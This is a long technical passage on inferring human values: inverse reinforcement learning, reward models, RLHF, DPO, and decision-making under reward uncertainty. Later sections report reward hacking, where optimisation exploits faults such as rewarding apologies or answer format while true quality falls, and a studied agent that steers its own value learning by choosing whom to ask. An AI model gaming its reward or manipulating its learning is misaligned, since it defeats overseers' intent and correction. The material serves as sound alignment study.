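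A follow-up paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes three ways for a model to surpass its sources. It can average out their errors, pick the right source for each question, or combine their skills in cases that none of them covers. The chess result is evidence only for the first, and Zhang and colleagues say that it does not show a model finding solutions that no human expert could devise. That limit is part of why imitation appeals to people who worry about what a more inventive agent might do.

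The humans who demonstrate routes for the courier take the better of two routes eight times in ten. A clone that always takes their most common route would take the better one every time, and so do better than any of them. But this works only because their mistakes are in the minority. If most of them walk round the lawn out of habit, even though nobody would mind if they crossed it, the clone will always walk round it too.

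## Inferring a utility function from behaviour and preferences

A courier agent trained by behavioural cloning stays on the paving however long the detour, because it has learned the habit without the reason for it. An agent at the third level instead infers a utility function and uses it to make its own plans.

The main gain is transfer, because the agent can compute a new policy for the same rewards when the map changes. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of motorway driving. Repeating an expert's path is useless there because the traffic is different each time, yet it is hard to specify how much a safe distance should count against speed or staying in the middle lane. An agent that knows the aim may also find a better way to reach it than the one demonstrated. The risk is that the agent will infer the wrong utility function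 and pursue it just as efficiently.

### Rewards that would make the behaviour optimal

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, started from a human who acts perfectly. Given the human's policy and the way actions change the state, they asked which reward functions make that policy optimal. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and let V(s) be the total reward the human can expect from state s onwards. The human's action a* in state s is optimal if, for every other action a,

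Σ P(s′ | s, a*)·V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a)·V(s′)

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives this from the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a state into the reward received now and the value of what follows. The reward for s itself drops out, because the human gets it whatever they do next. Since V is a weighted sum of rewards, the conditions are linear inequalities, which computers can solve quickly.

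Too many reward functions satisfy these conditions. If every reward is zero, both sides are zero and every policy is optimal, including the human's. To exclude such answers, Ng and Russell choose the rewards that put the human's actions furthest ahead of the alternatives, with a penalty on large rewards. This gives a definite answer, but preferring it is a convention that does not come from the data.

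In the courier example, the human's behaviour leaves the penalty for crossing the lawn largely undetermined. Suppose each step has a penalty of 1 and crossing the lawn adds an unknown penalty g. The human's 12-step walk on paving is optimal if the 8-step route across the lawn has a total penalty, 8 + g, of at least 12. If the human is perfectly rational, we can therefore infer only that g is at least 4, and the walk is equally consistent with a g of 5 or 500.

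### Matching what the human's behaviour adds up to

Abbeel and Ng found a way round the problem that does not require the right rewards. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, r(s) = w·φ(s), such as "on the grass" or "in the middle lane". The expected value of a policy π is then

w·μ(π), where μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γ·φ(s₁) + γ²·φ(s₂) + …]

The vector μ(π) lists the average discounted total of each feature under the policy π. If an agent's totals are within distance ε of the human's, its value is within ε of the human's for any weights of limited size. The algorithm brings the totals close as follows.

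1. Start with any policy and compute its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the human beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is ε or less.
4. Otherwise compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and return to step 2.

When the algorithm stops, a random mixture of the collected policies comes within ε of the human's totals. Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds this takes is limited and grows only slightly faster than the number of features. They also note that the algorithm may never recover the human's actual weights.

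That gap affects both of the gains described above. If the human crosses the lawn by mistake on one trip in five, a courier with the same totals also crosses it on one trip in five, so the method aims only to match the human. The totals don't transfer either, since 12 steps of paving on one map mean nothing on another. Only the weights would transfer, and the guarantee doesn't cover them.

### Maximum entropy and the taxi drivers of Pittsburgh

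Many mixtures of policies can produce the same feature totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose between them with a principle from statistics. Among all the probability distributions over paths that match the human's totals, they take the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that adds no preferences beyond those the totals require. When actions have predictable results, that distribution has a simple form:

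P(path) = exp(θ·f(path)) / Z

Here f(path) contains the path's feature totals, θ contains the feature weights, and Z, the sum of exp(θ·f) over all paths, makes the probabilities add up to 1. The learning algorithm raises a feature's weight if the human's demonstrated paths contain more of that feature than the paths the model predicts, and lowers it if they contain less.

Ziebart and colleagues tested this on GPS recordings from 25 taxi drivers, who covered over 100,000 miles around Pittsburgh in 12 weeks. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, and 22 features described each route, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. The model learned from a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the route of each of the other 7,403 from its start and destination.

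| Method | Average share of the distance predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Choice at each junction | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

In the third row's model, drivers choose one turn at a time and are more likely to choose better turns. This can give equally good routes different probabilities. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first street. Choosing turn by turn gives the separate route a probability of 50% and each of the others 25%, whereas the maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third.

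The improvement over the fastest route is modest, at about six percentage points of distance. The test also measures only how well the weights predict what drivers do in a familiar city, which doesn't show that the weights capture what drivers want. A later version, maximum causal entropy, handles actions with random results. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called it the most popular formulation at the time.

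### The courier's posterior

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that behaviour usually contains too little information to single out one reward function, so the agent should keep a probability for each. To do this it needs to know how likely the human's action would be under each candidate. They use a Boltzmann rule, in which a human picks better options more often but not always:

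P(option) = exp(β·U(option)) / Σ exp(β·U(other)), summed over all the options including the chosen one

The number β measures how reliably the human picks the best option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they get closer to always picking the best one.

For the courier, take β = 0.5 and the two routes of the human's walk. Under hypothesis A (a lawn penalty of 10), the paving costs 12 and the lawn 18. Under B (no penalty), they cost 12 and 8. Utilities are negative costs, so

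P(paving | A) = exp(−6) / [exp(−6) + exp(−9)] = 0.953

P(paving | B) = exp(−6) / [exp(−6) + exp(−4)] = 0.119

P(A | paving) = 0.953 × 0.5 / (0.953 × 0.5 + 0.119 × 0.5) = 0.889

The walk therefore raises the probability of A from 50% to about 89%. The earlier estimate of 80% assumed that the human picks the better route eight times in ten regardless of how much better it is. The Boltzmann rule makes expensive mistakes rarer than cheap ones. The result also depends on β:

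| β | P(paving given A) | P(paving given B) | Posterior for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.646 | 0.401 | 0.617 |
| 0.5 | 0.953 | 0.119 | 0.889 |
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.018 | 0.982 |

If the human takes the same walk again, the posterior at β = 0.5 rises to 0.985. This calculation treats the second walk as a new decision, but someone who walks the same way every day out of habit may not be deciding each time.

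The agent can calculate these probabilities directly when there are only two hypotheses, but it has to sample when each of a thousand states has its own unknown reward. Ramachandran and Amir use a random walk through the possible reward functions that spends more time on the more probable ones. In simulated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, they generated demonstrations from two imperfect agents, one that had not finished learning and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Their method recovered rewards closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's did, and its policies lost less reward. They also show that if the human's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's answer is the single most probable reward function under a particular prior, in which most rewards are likely to be close to zero. In this view, the penalty on large rewards is an assumption about the world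 that a user can replace with a better one.

### Preference judgments and reward models

A human who can't demonstrate a task may still be able to judge it. The usual model for such judgments is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(first preferred to second) = exp(r₁) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)] = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two behaviours and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. This is the Boltzmann rule with two options and β absorbed into the scores. If the courier had shown the human both routes and the human had picked the paving, the posterior for A would again be 0.889.

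Only differences between scores matter. Adding 100 to both changes nothing, so comparisons can never show how good an answer is in absolute terms.

A reward model is a neural network that learns these scores. For a language model, its input is a prompt x and an answer y. Training adjusts it to minimise

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

over many comparisons, where y_w is the answer the human preferred and y_l the other one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the reward model in place of the human:

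1. Developers start with a model that has been through supervised fine-tuning and keep an unchanged copy of it as a reference.
2. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and people choose the better ones.
3. Supervised learning fits a reward model to these choices.
4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty, with a weight λ, discourages the model from moving far from the reference copy.
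5. Developers may collect new comparisons between the updated model's answers and repeat the process.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns against treating this as supervised fine-tuning with a different loss, because the answers come from a policy that changes during training. Covariate shift, which also affects behavioural clones, therefore affects the reward model. It has to score answers unlike those it learned from, and the policy moves towards whatever answers get high scores.

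### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model. It relies on the fact that step 4 has a known solution. For a reward r and penalty weight λ, the best policy is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x)·exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

where π_ref is the reference copy and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = λ·log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + λ·log Z(x)

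The last term is the same for every answer to the same prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one score from another. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy and the reference:

−log σ(λ·log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − λ·log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)])

Suppose the reference policy gives two answers a probability of 10% each, and training changes those probabilities to 20% and 5%. With λ = 1, the trained policy implies that people prefer the first answer 80% of the time, because its probability doubled while the other's halved.

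This makes DPO hard to place among the levels. Its training looks like behavioural cloning, since it fits a policy to a fixed set of human data and (in its basic form) never tries out new answers. But the policy also contains a reward function that can be extracted and used to score other models' answers. *RewardBench* (2024), a collection of test cases for reward models, uses this function to rank DPO models alongside ordinary reward models. DPO therefore learns a utility function but omits the separate planning step that usually accompanies it at the third level, in which an agent uses the function to search for behaviour that nobody showed it.

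### Demonstrations, comparisons and corrections as choices

The courier's posterior was the same whether it was based on a walk or on a comparison of the same two routes. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) generalises this by treating almost anything a person does around a robot as a choice from a set of options, made according to the Boltzmann rule. To interpret the choice, the robot needs to know what the options were and which robot behaviour each option stands for.

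| What the human does | The options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two routes | The two routes | The route itself |
| Demonstrates a route | Every route they could have taken | The route itself |
| Pushes the robot as it moves | Every push they could have given | The planned path, smoothly deformed to follow the push |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or leaving it on | The path so far, then standing still; or the rest of the planned path |

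A correction is the least obvious of these. When the human nudges the courier away from the edge of the lawn, they change its position at only one moment. The courier works out a whole route that bends smoothly through the new position, and does the same for other nudges the human could have given. It then updates its posterior as if the human had chosen between those routes. Without this update, the nudge would affect only the current trip.

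Jeon and colleagues illustrate the differences with a robot that has to cross a room with a rug. When a human prefers a path round the rug to one over it, this rules out half of the possible reward functions, those in which going on the rug is good. The comparison gives no information about how much reaching the goal is worth, because both paths reach it. A demonstration of the path round the rug does give this information and rules out more reward functions, because the human could also have taken other paths, including ones that don't reach the goal.

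That advantage depends on the robot considering the right alternatives. In a comparison, it shows the human the options, but for a demonstration it has to guess them, and Jeon and colleagues note that a wrong guess makes the inference worse. A fence round the lawn that the courier doesn't know about causes this kind of error.

### Learning from ranked attempts

Even with a good model of choice, a utility function inferred from poor demonstrations can favour similarly poor behaviour. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, criticise earlier inverse reinforcement learning for seeking rewards that make the demonstrator appear nearly optimal. Their method, T-REX, instead seeks rewards that explain a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best. A network assigns a reward to each moment of play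 and is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss to give higher total rewards to stretches from better attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning then maximises the learned reward. All-zero rewards are no longer a solution, because they can't explain why one attempt ranks above another.

Brown and colleagues took 12 demonstrations for each of eight Atari games from a program at different stages of learning, and ranked them by their real scores. They hid the score and the number of lives, and trained the reward network on short clips in every game except one, which needed whole attempts. They compared their method with BCO, which learns to copy the demonstrator from observations, and GAIL, which trains a policy until a second network can't distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's.

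| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | BCO | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 568 | 355.5 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 13 | 0.28 |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | 8 | 0.28 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | −21 | −21 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 | 150 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | 88 | 370.2 |

T-REX outscored the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, and more than doubled its score in four. This is a stronger kind of improvement than that of the chess models, which combined moves that weak players already made. In Q\*bert, for example, the agent repeatedly lured an enemy into jumping off the edge, which none of the demonstrations showed.

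These results call for caution because the demonstrations were deliberately mediocre and the table gives the best average from three training runs. The Q\*bert score is also less of a success than it looks. When Brown and colleagues compared the learned reward with real scores in that game, it predicted them poorly, so the agent seems to have found a high-scoring trick partly by luck. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games than for winning ones, and in Hero the agent scored nothing.

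The ranking does not have to be perfect. In a simulated hopping task, T-REX still worked when up to about 15% of the pairs were ranked wrongly. Paid online workers ranked 63% to 88% of pairs correctly, depending on the game, and the agent trained on their rankings still beat the demonstrator in five of eight games. When the demonstrations came from novice human players and the rankings were correct, the agent beat the best human attempt in three of five games.

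T-REX extrapolates from ranked examples. If a human ranks walks of 20, 16 and 12 steps from worst to best, the courier may learn that shorter is better and look for a walk of 10. The ranking does not show whether the human would prefer a walk that short, or what they would think of a shortcut through a flower bed that none of the ranked walks touched.

### What unlimited data leaves open

More data would help with that, but no amount would close every gap. This is clearest when the human never makes a mistake. If the courier watched such a human take the same 12-step walk a million times, it could still infer only that the lawn penalty g is at least 4.

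*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) groups together reward functions that would produce exactly the same data, so no amount of that data can separate them. The ambiguity is harmless for a given task if every function in the group leads to the same decision there. On the new delivery, the paving costs 21 and the lawn 12 + g, so the courier should cross the lawn if g is below 9 and stay off it if g is above 9. Demonstrations on the human's own route can't settle this, however many there are, because every g above 4 favours the paving there.

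One kind of ambiguity is always harmless. Pick any number Φ(s) for each place and change the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

r′(s, s′) = r(s, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ = 1, the added terms along a trip cancel to leave Φ(end) − Φ(start). The total reward of every route between the same two places changes by this same amount, so the best route stays the best. Adding these terms, which researchers call potential shaping, preserves the optimal policies in every environment as long as Φ is zero wherever a task can end.

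Observing the human in varied situations reduces the harmful kind of ambiguity. If the courier also saw the human make the 21-step delivery, it would learn whether the penalty is above or below 9. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a general version for humans whose choices are partly random in a known way. Seeing them act on the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant.

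The human's randomness lets the courier estimate g, even on a single route, by counting how often the human takes the paving. At β = 0.5, a human takes it on 73% of walks if g is 6 and on 95% if g is 10, whereas a perfect human always takes it in both cases. The frequency of mistakes thus shows how strong a preference is, as long as the agent knows how error-prone the human is. Otherwise, values and errors become hard to separate.

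Preference judgments have a similar gap. If a perfectly consistent person ranks an on-time delivery above a late one, and a late one above none, the ranking does not show whether a guaranteed late delivery is better than an even chance of on-time delivery or no delivery. To work that out, the agent needs to know how far apart the outcomes are in utility, which it can learn from how often people change their minds or by asking about the gamble itself.

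### When a better score means a worse result

So far the problem has been missing information, but a learned reward can also be wrong, and optimisation tends to expose its errors. Suppose the courier's reward model has learned to penalise green, because all the places to avoid in its data were grass. It works well on ordinary routes, but a planner that searches thousands of routes will eventually find the one through the flower bed, which the model doesn't penalise because the bare soil is brown.

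*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) reduces the problem to three possible answers. The model originally gives them with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%, and their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The learned reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature. Suppose that only the third answer has this feature, to the full value of 1. Its learned reward is then 0.64, ahead of 0.54 and 0.36 for the others. Using the formula for the best policy from the section on DPO, a smaller λ means stronger optimisation:

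| λ | Probability of the third answer | Average learned reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 2% | 0.454 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.525 | 0.818 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.559 | 0.780 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.626 | 0.471 |
| 0.01 | 99.9% | 0.640 | 0.401 |

True quality rises at first because the reward model correctly scores the first answer above the second. Then the rare third answer becomes dominant, and true quality falls below where it started. The learned reward keeps improving throughout, so anyone tracking only that would miss the decline.

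Gao, Schulman and Hilton found the same hill shape in language models in 2023. They used a stronger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward, so they could measure it at every stage. According to *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the position of the peak depends on the size of the reward model, the amount of preference data and the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that over-optimisation also occurs in DPO, which has no separate reward model, sometimes before the first pass through the data is finished. The survey also reports it when a system only generates many answers and keeps the one that scores best.

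*Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models on medical questions with rewards from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer, and tested them on a different set of medical questions. The training score and a more trustworthy score both rose until about step 240, when the trustworthy score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, the training score had risen to 72% and the trustworthy score had fallen to about 28%. On science questions, the trustworthy score fell by 22 points. Models can exploit trivial faults in a reward. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers that contained an apology. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model that answered questions about charts received rewards only for the format of its answers. Its reward rose to 4.7 times its starting value, while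 its accuracy rose to 1.1 times its starting value.

### How good reward models are now

Researchers test reward models mainly by how accurately they pick the better answer. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor to the original RewardBench, and models score about 20 points lower on it, on average. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), in most of the new test's 1,865 cases the model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing there would be right 25% of the time.

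It is less clear whether accuracy on such tests predicts the quality of the trained policy. Malik and colleagues report that scores on their test correlate highly with how well reward models perform in use. But *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation for the original test among the best models, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites experiments in which reward models of similar accuracy produced policies of very different quality. The over-optimisation curve suggests that this happens because a fixed test measures accuracy on existing answers, while training produces new ones and concentrates on those that the reward model overrates.

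Preferences that vary between people seem especially hard to test for. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared how reward models ranked on three tests with the quality of the policies trained against those models. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, its own test scored 0.37 and the other two scored 0.03 and 0.14. The values suggest that only six models were ranked, so even the highest is weak evidence.

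A reward model's accuracy also doesn't show whose values it has absorbed. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) questions whether progress on standard tests reduces social bias, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces some of the bias to the language models that developers build reward models from. If so, some of what a reward model seems to infer from human judgments was already in the underlying language model.

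Developers can correct particular faults, for instance by balancing the data so that longer answers don't win more often. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* argues that these fixes work only for faults the designer has thought of. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends checking the finished system against human judgments that were not used in training. This check can detect a policy that has started to get worse, but it requires people who can tell a good answer from one that only looks good.

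## Acting when the utility function is uncertain

A reward model commits the agent to a single utility function. The courier's posterior still leaves an 11% chance that the human doesn't care about the lawn, and an agent at the fourth level accounts for that chance when it acts.

For the courier, this changes the decision. The new delivery costs 21 on the paving, and over the lawn 22 if A is true (a lawn penalty of 10) or 12 if B is true (none). A courier that acts on its single most probable hypothesis, A, takes the paving. A courier that averages over the posterior computes

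paving: 0.889 × (−21) + 0.111 × (−21) = −21

lawn: 0.889 × (−22) + 0.111 × (−12) = −20.89

and crosses the lawn, although it is 89% sure that the paving is better. Crossing loses 1 if A is true and saves 9 if B is true, and a courier that considers only the most probable hypothesis ignores how unequal these stakes are. The decision is close. Once the probability of A passes 90%, the paving wins, so seeing the human take the same walk a second time (which raises it to 98.5%) would send the courier back to the paving.

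### Dewey's value learner

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, put this kind of choice in a general form. He was worried that a very capable reinforcement learning agent would pursue its rewards even where they differ from what people want. His alternative, the value learner, starts with a pool of possible utility functions and a rule for what counts as evidence about them. In slightly simplified notation, it chooses the action

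a* = argmax over a of Σ_h P(h | past, a) · Σ_U P(U | h) · U(h)

- "past" is everything the agent has done and observed so far, and a is a possible next action.
- h is a complete history, meaning one way in which the whole sequence of actions and observations could turn out.
- P(h | past, a) is the probability of that history if the agent now does a.
- U(h) is the score that one utility function in the pool gives to the history.
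- P(U | h) is the probability that the agent would give to U after going through h.

The inner sum averages a single history's scores over the utility functions. The outer sum averages the results over all the histories that could follow a, and argmax picks the action with the highest total. In the courier's delivery, each route leads to one history, and the courier learns nothing about the grass from taking it, so the formula reduces to the two lines of arithmetic above.

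This defines ideal behaviour, but no computer could add up every possible history of a realistic world. Scoring complete histories raises problems even in theory. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, to a wider class of utility functions. Some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history, and one interpretation treats the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. The designer then has to decide what utility to assign to an unfinished history.

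### Why averaging does not make an agent cautious

Suppose the agent already has all the evidence it will ever get, so that each utility function U_i has a fixed probability p_i. Let P(h | π) be the probability that policy π leads to history h. Then

Σ_i p_i · [Σ_h P(h | π) · U_i(h)] = Σ_h P(h | π) · [Σ_i p_i · U_i(h)]

The left side is the policy's expected utility under each function, averaged over the posterior. The right side is its expected utility under one function, the mean of all the U_i. Both sides add up the same products in a different order, so they are equal for every policy, and the same policy is best by both measures. The proof assumes that the p_i are the same in every history and that the effects of the agent's actions do not depend on which utility function is true.

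The averaging courier therefore behaves exactly like one that is certain the lawn penalty is 8.89 (0.889 × 10), a value that neither hypothesis contains. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Inverse Reward Design* that an agent that maximises expected reward in this way ignores the uncertainty it has computed.

Averaging can still keep an agent away from danger. A 1% chance that crossing the lawn has a penalty of 1,000 adds 10 to the mean penalty, which would be enough to keep the courier on the paving. A courier that was certain of a penalty of 10 would also stay on the paving. Averaging has this effect only if the agent's hypotheses include the possible loss and the loss is large enough given its probability.

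### Steering the evidence

If more evidence is still to come, P(U | h) differs between histories. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows that the agent still maximises a single function. However, that function scores each history partly by what the agent concludes about U in that history. This gives the agent a reason to seek information. If the rule for learning from evidence is badly designed, it can also give the agent a reason to steer its learning towards a utility function that is easy to satisfy.

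In the researchers' example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the first answer as final. The simulated version uses a robot on a small grid. The robot earns 10 for reaching some money if "banker" is correct, or 1 for reaching a stethoscope if "doctor" is correct, and loses 0.1 for each step. The researchers count the mother's answer as correct.

In one test, the robot knew that both parents would say "doctor", and it learned to ask neither of them. Its learning rule gave each career a probability of 50% until a parent had spoken, so it calculated that going straight to the money was worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Its true reward was −0.1, whereas fetching the stethoscope would have earned it 0.9. In another test, the robot knew that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". It still went to ask the mother before going to the money, which earned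 it 9.5 instead of the 9.9 it would have earned by going directly.

The robot's rule treats an answer as making a career correct, when the answer should only be evidence about which career was already correct. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if it only learns facts about the environment that the agent can't change. Bayes' rule has this property when the hypotheses are about what the human already wants. An agent that knows what the answer will be then updates before asking, and it can't expect a question to move its posterior in a direction it chooses. Armstrong's earlier *Motivated Value Selection* (2015) avoids the problem differently, with an "indifferent" agent. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify the learning process while the agent runs, the agent will almost certainly be able to steer it.

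### Utility functions on different scales

The robot's behaviour in that example depended on money being worth ten times as much as the stethoscope. Every agent that averages utility functions faces the problem of whether "ten times as much" means anything, because multiplying a utility function by a positive number changes its weight in the average without changing any of the preferences it describes.

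The courier's two hypotheses share a unit, because a step costs 1 under both. If the designer had written B with a cost of 0.1 per step, B would describe the same preferences but give the paving −2.1 and the lawn −1.2. The paving would then have the higher average. Another convention sets the best option to 1 and the worst to 0 under each hypothesis.

| Scale | Paving | Lawn | Courier takes |
|---|---|---|---|
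| A step costs 1 under both hypotheses | −21 | −20.89 | the lawn |
| A step costs 1 under A and 0.1 under B | −18.90 | −19.69 | the paving |
| Best option 1 and worst option 0 under each | 0.889 | 0.111 | the paving |

With only two options, the last convention amounts to a vote weighted by probability, so the most probable hypothesis always determines the choice and the size of the stakes again has no effect.

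Under the Boltzmann rule, a person who makes fewer mistakes must either care more or choose more carefully, but their behavior alone doesn't show which. For example, a human with β = 0.5 and a step cost of 1 behaves exactly like one with β = 5 and a step cost of 0.1. The agent can infer the scale of the utility function from the data only if it assumes that the human is equally reliable under every hypothesis.

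A common unit is easy to defend for the courier, since a step takes the same time whether or not anyone cares about the grass. It is harder to defend when the hypotheses disagree about what matters at all. Economists have the same problem when they add up different people's utilities, and it has no generally accepted solution. A designer who averages over utility functions has to choose a convention for comparing them, and that choice can determine what the agent does.

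### Planning for bad cases

To make an agent cautious, the designer needs to change the decision rule. The simplest cautious rule picks the option with the best worst-case result across all hypotheses. On the original scale, the worst result is −21 for the paving and −22 for the lawn, so the courier takes the paving, and would do so even if A had a probability of one in a million. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) warn in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* that such rules produce cars that never merge onto a busy highway.

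Their method, BROIL, lets the designer choose a compromise by maximising

w · (average utility) + (1 − w) · (average utility in the worst cases)

where w is between 0 and 1. The worst cases are a fixed share of the posterior, such as the 5% in which the policy does worst. Economists call this second average the conditional value at risk. For the courier's lawn route, the worst 5% falls entirely under A, so the score is −20.89·w − 22·(1 − w). This beats the paving's −21 only if w is above about 0.9.

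In one experiment, an agent had to decide when to replace the parts of an ageing machine in a simulated factory. Doing nothing had a low average cost, but the risk of a very high cost grew as the machine aged. The agent never replaced anything with w = 1, while with w = 0 it always replaced parts in the oldest of the four stages and sometimes in the two stages before it. Values in between made average performance slightly worse but greatly improved results in the worst 1% of cases.

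Adding a constant to every option's score under one hypothesis can reverse a cautious agent's choice, because the agent compares worst cases. It makes no difference to an averaging agent, since every option gains the same amount. Suppose the courier scores routes relative to the lawn, so the lawn scores 0 under both hypotheses and the paving scores +1 under A and −9 under B. The paving has the lower worst case, so a cautious courier crosses the lawn. If the courier scores routes relative to the paving instead, the paving scores 0 under both hypotheses and the lawn scores −1 under A and +9 under B, so the courier stays on the paving. In an appendix, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the general form of this example and conclude that rewards need a reference point.

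The reference point also mattered in BROIL's second experiment, where a single demonstration kept to white cells and avoided red ones. The agent had to find its way out of a region the demonstration never reached. When it planned for the worst absolute results, it took a shortcut through a red cell, because white cells might carry a penalty too and the detour crossed more of them. It avoided red cells completely when it planned for the worst results relative to the demonstrator.

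*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) explains that an agent using the demonstrator as its reference point imitates the demonstrator where the posterior is uncertain, but can outperform the demonstrator where the posterior is confident. The courier would stay on the paving as long as it was unsure about the grass, but would still take any shortcut between paved paths.

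### A written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design applies these ideas to rewards that a programmer has written down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start from the observation that designers write a reward with particular situations in mind. They treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one, in the same way that a demonstration is evidence:

P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β · V)

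V is the intended utility a robot would earn on average by following the written reward in the environment the designer had in mind. β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Applying Bayes' rule to this model of the designer gives a posterior over intended rewards.

Suppose the courier's designer could have written a reward with a grass penalty of 10 or one without, and wrote the one without. If the designer had the human's original walk in mind, a robot following this reward would cross the lawn. That would lower utility by 18 if A were true, compared with 12 under the other reward. At β = 0.5, the designer would leave out the penalty about 5% of the time under A and 88% under B, so the probability of A falls from 50% to about 5%. If the designer's map had no grass on it, both rewards would have led to the same behaviour there, so the missing penalty is no evidence about A,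 and its probability stays at 50%.

At 50%, the average penalty for crossing the lawn on the new delivery is 17, so a courier that plans by the average would still cross it. That is why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine inverse reward design with worst-case planning.

They tested the combination in Lavaland, a simulated grid where a robot must reach a target. The training maps contained only dirt, grass and targets, while 5% of each test map was lava, which the designer's reward did not cover. In the simpler versions, the robot received a direct signal for each type of terrain. In the harder versions, it received only 50 numerical readings per cell, and the designer's reward came either from a linear fit to those readings or from a classifier trained only on the three familiar types.

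A robot that took the written reward literally often drove into the lava. Inverse reward design reduced this substantially, including in the version with raw readings. When two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed about lava, with one indicating a target, the robot using inverse reward design went to a target on which both agreed. Every method did worse with the classifier, which sometimes labelled lava as a target before the robot could account for its uncertainty.

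The experiment is a fairly easy test. The researchers picked the rewards themselves or drew them at random, instead of collecting them from human designers. They also chose the planning method after comparing several in Lavaland. The average of the features seen in training worked best as the reference point, and they suspect this is because the test maps usually contained a route much like the training ones. The method also makes the robot avoid everything unfamiliar, so it would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava.

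All these methods protect only against errors that the hypotheses cover. Hadfield-Menell's thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), shows that a robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about can keep choosing badly indefinitely. For example, worst-case planning won't keep the courier out of flower beds if none of its hypotheses includes them.

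### Exploring where the demonstrator did not

A posterior over rewards can also help when the demonstrator knows more than the agent. A courier agent trained only to copy a human could never learn to read the notice board, because the human already knew which door was open and didn't need to read it. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) shows how an agent that infers rewards could learn to read it.

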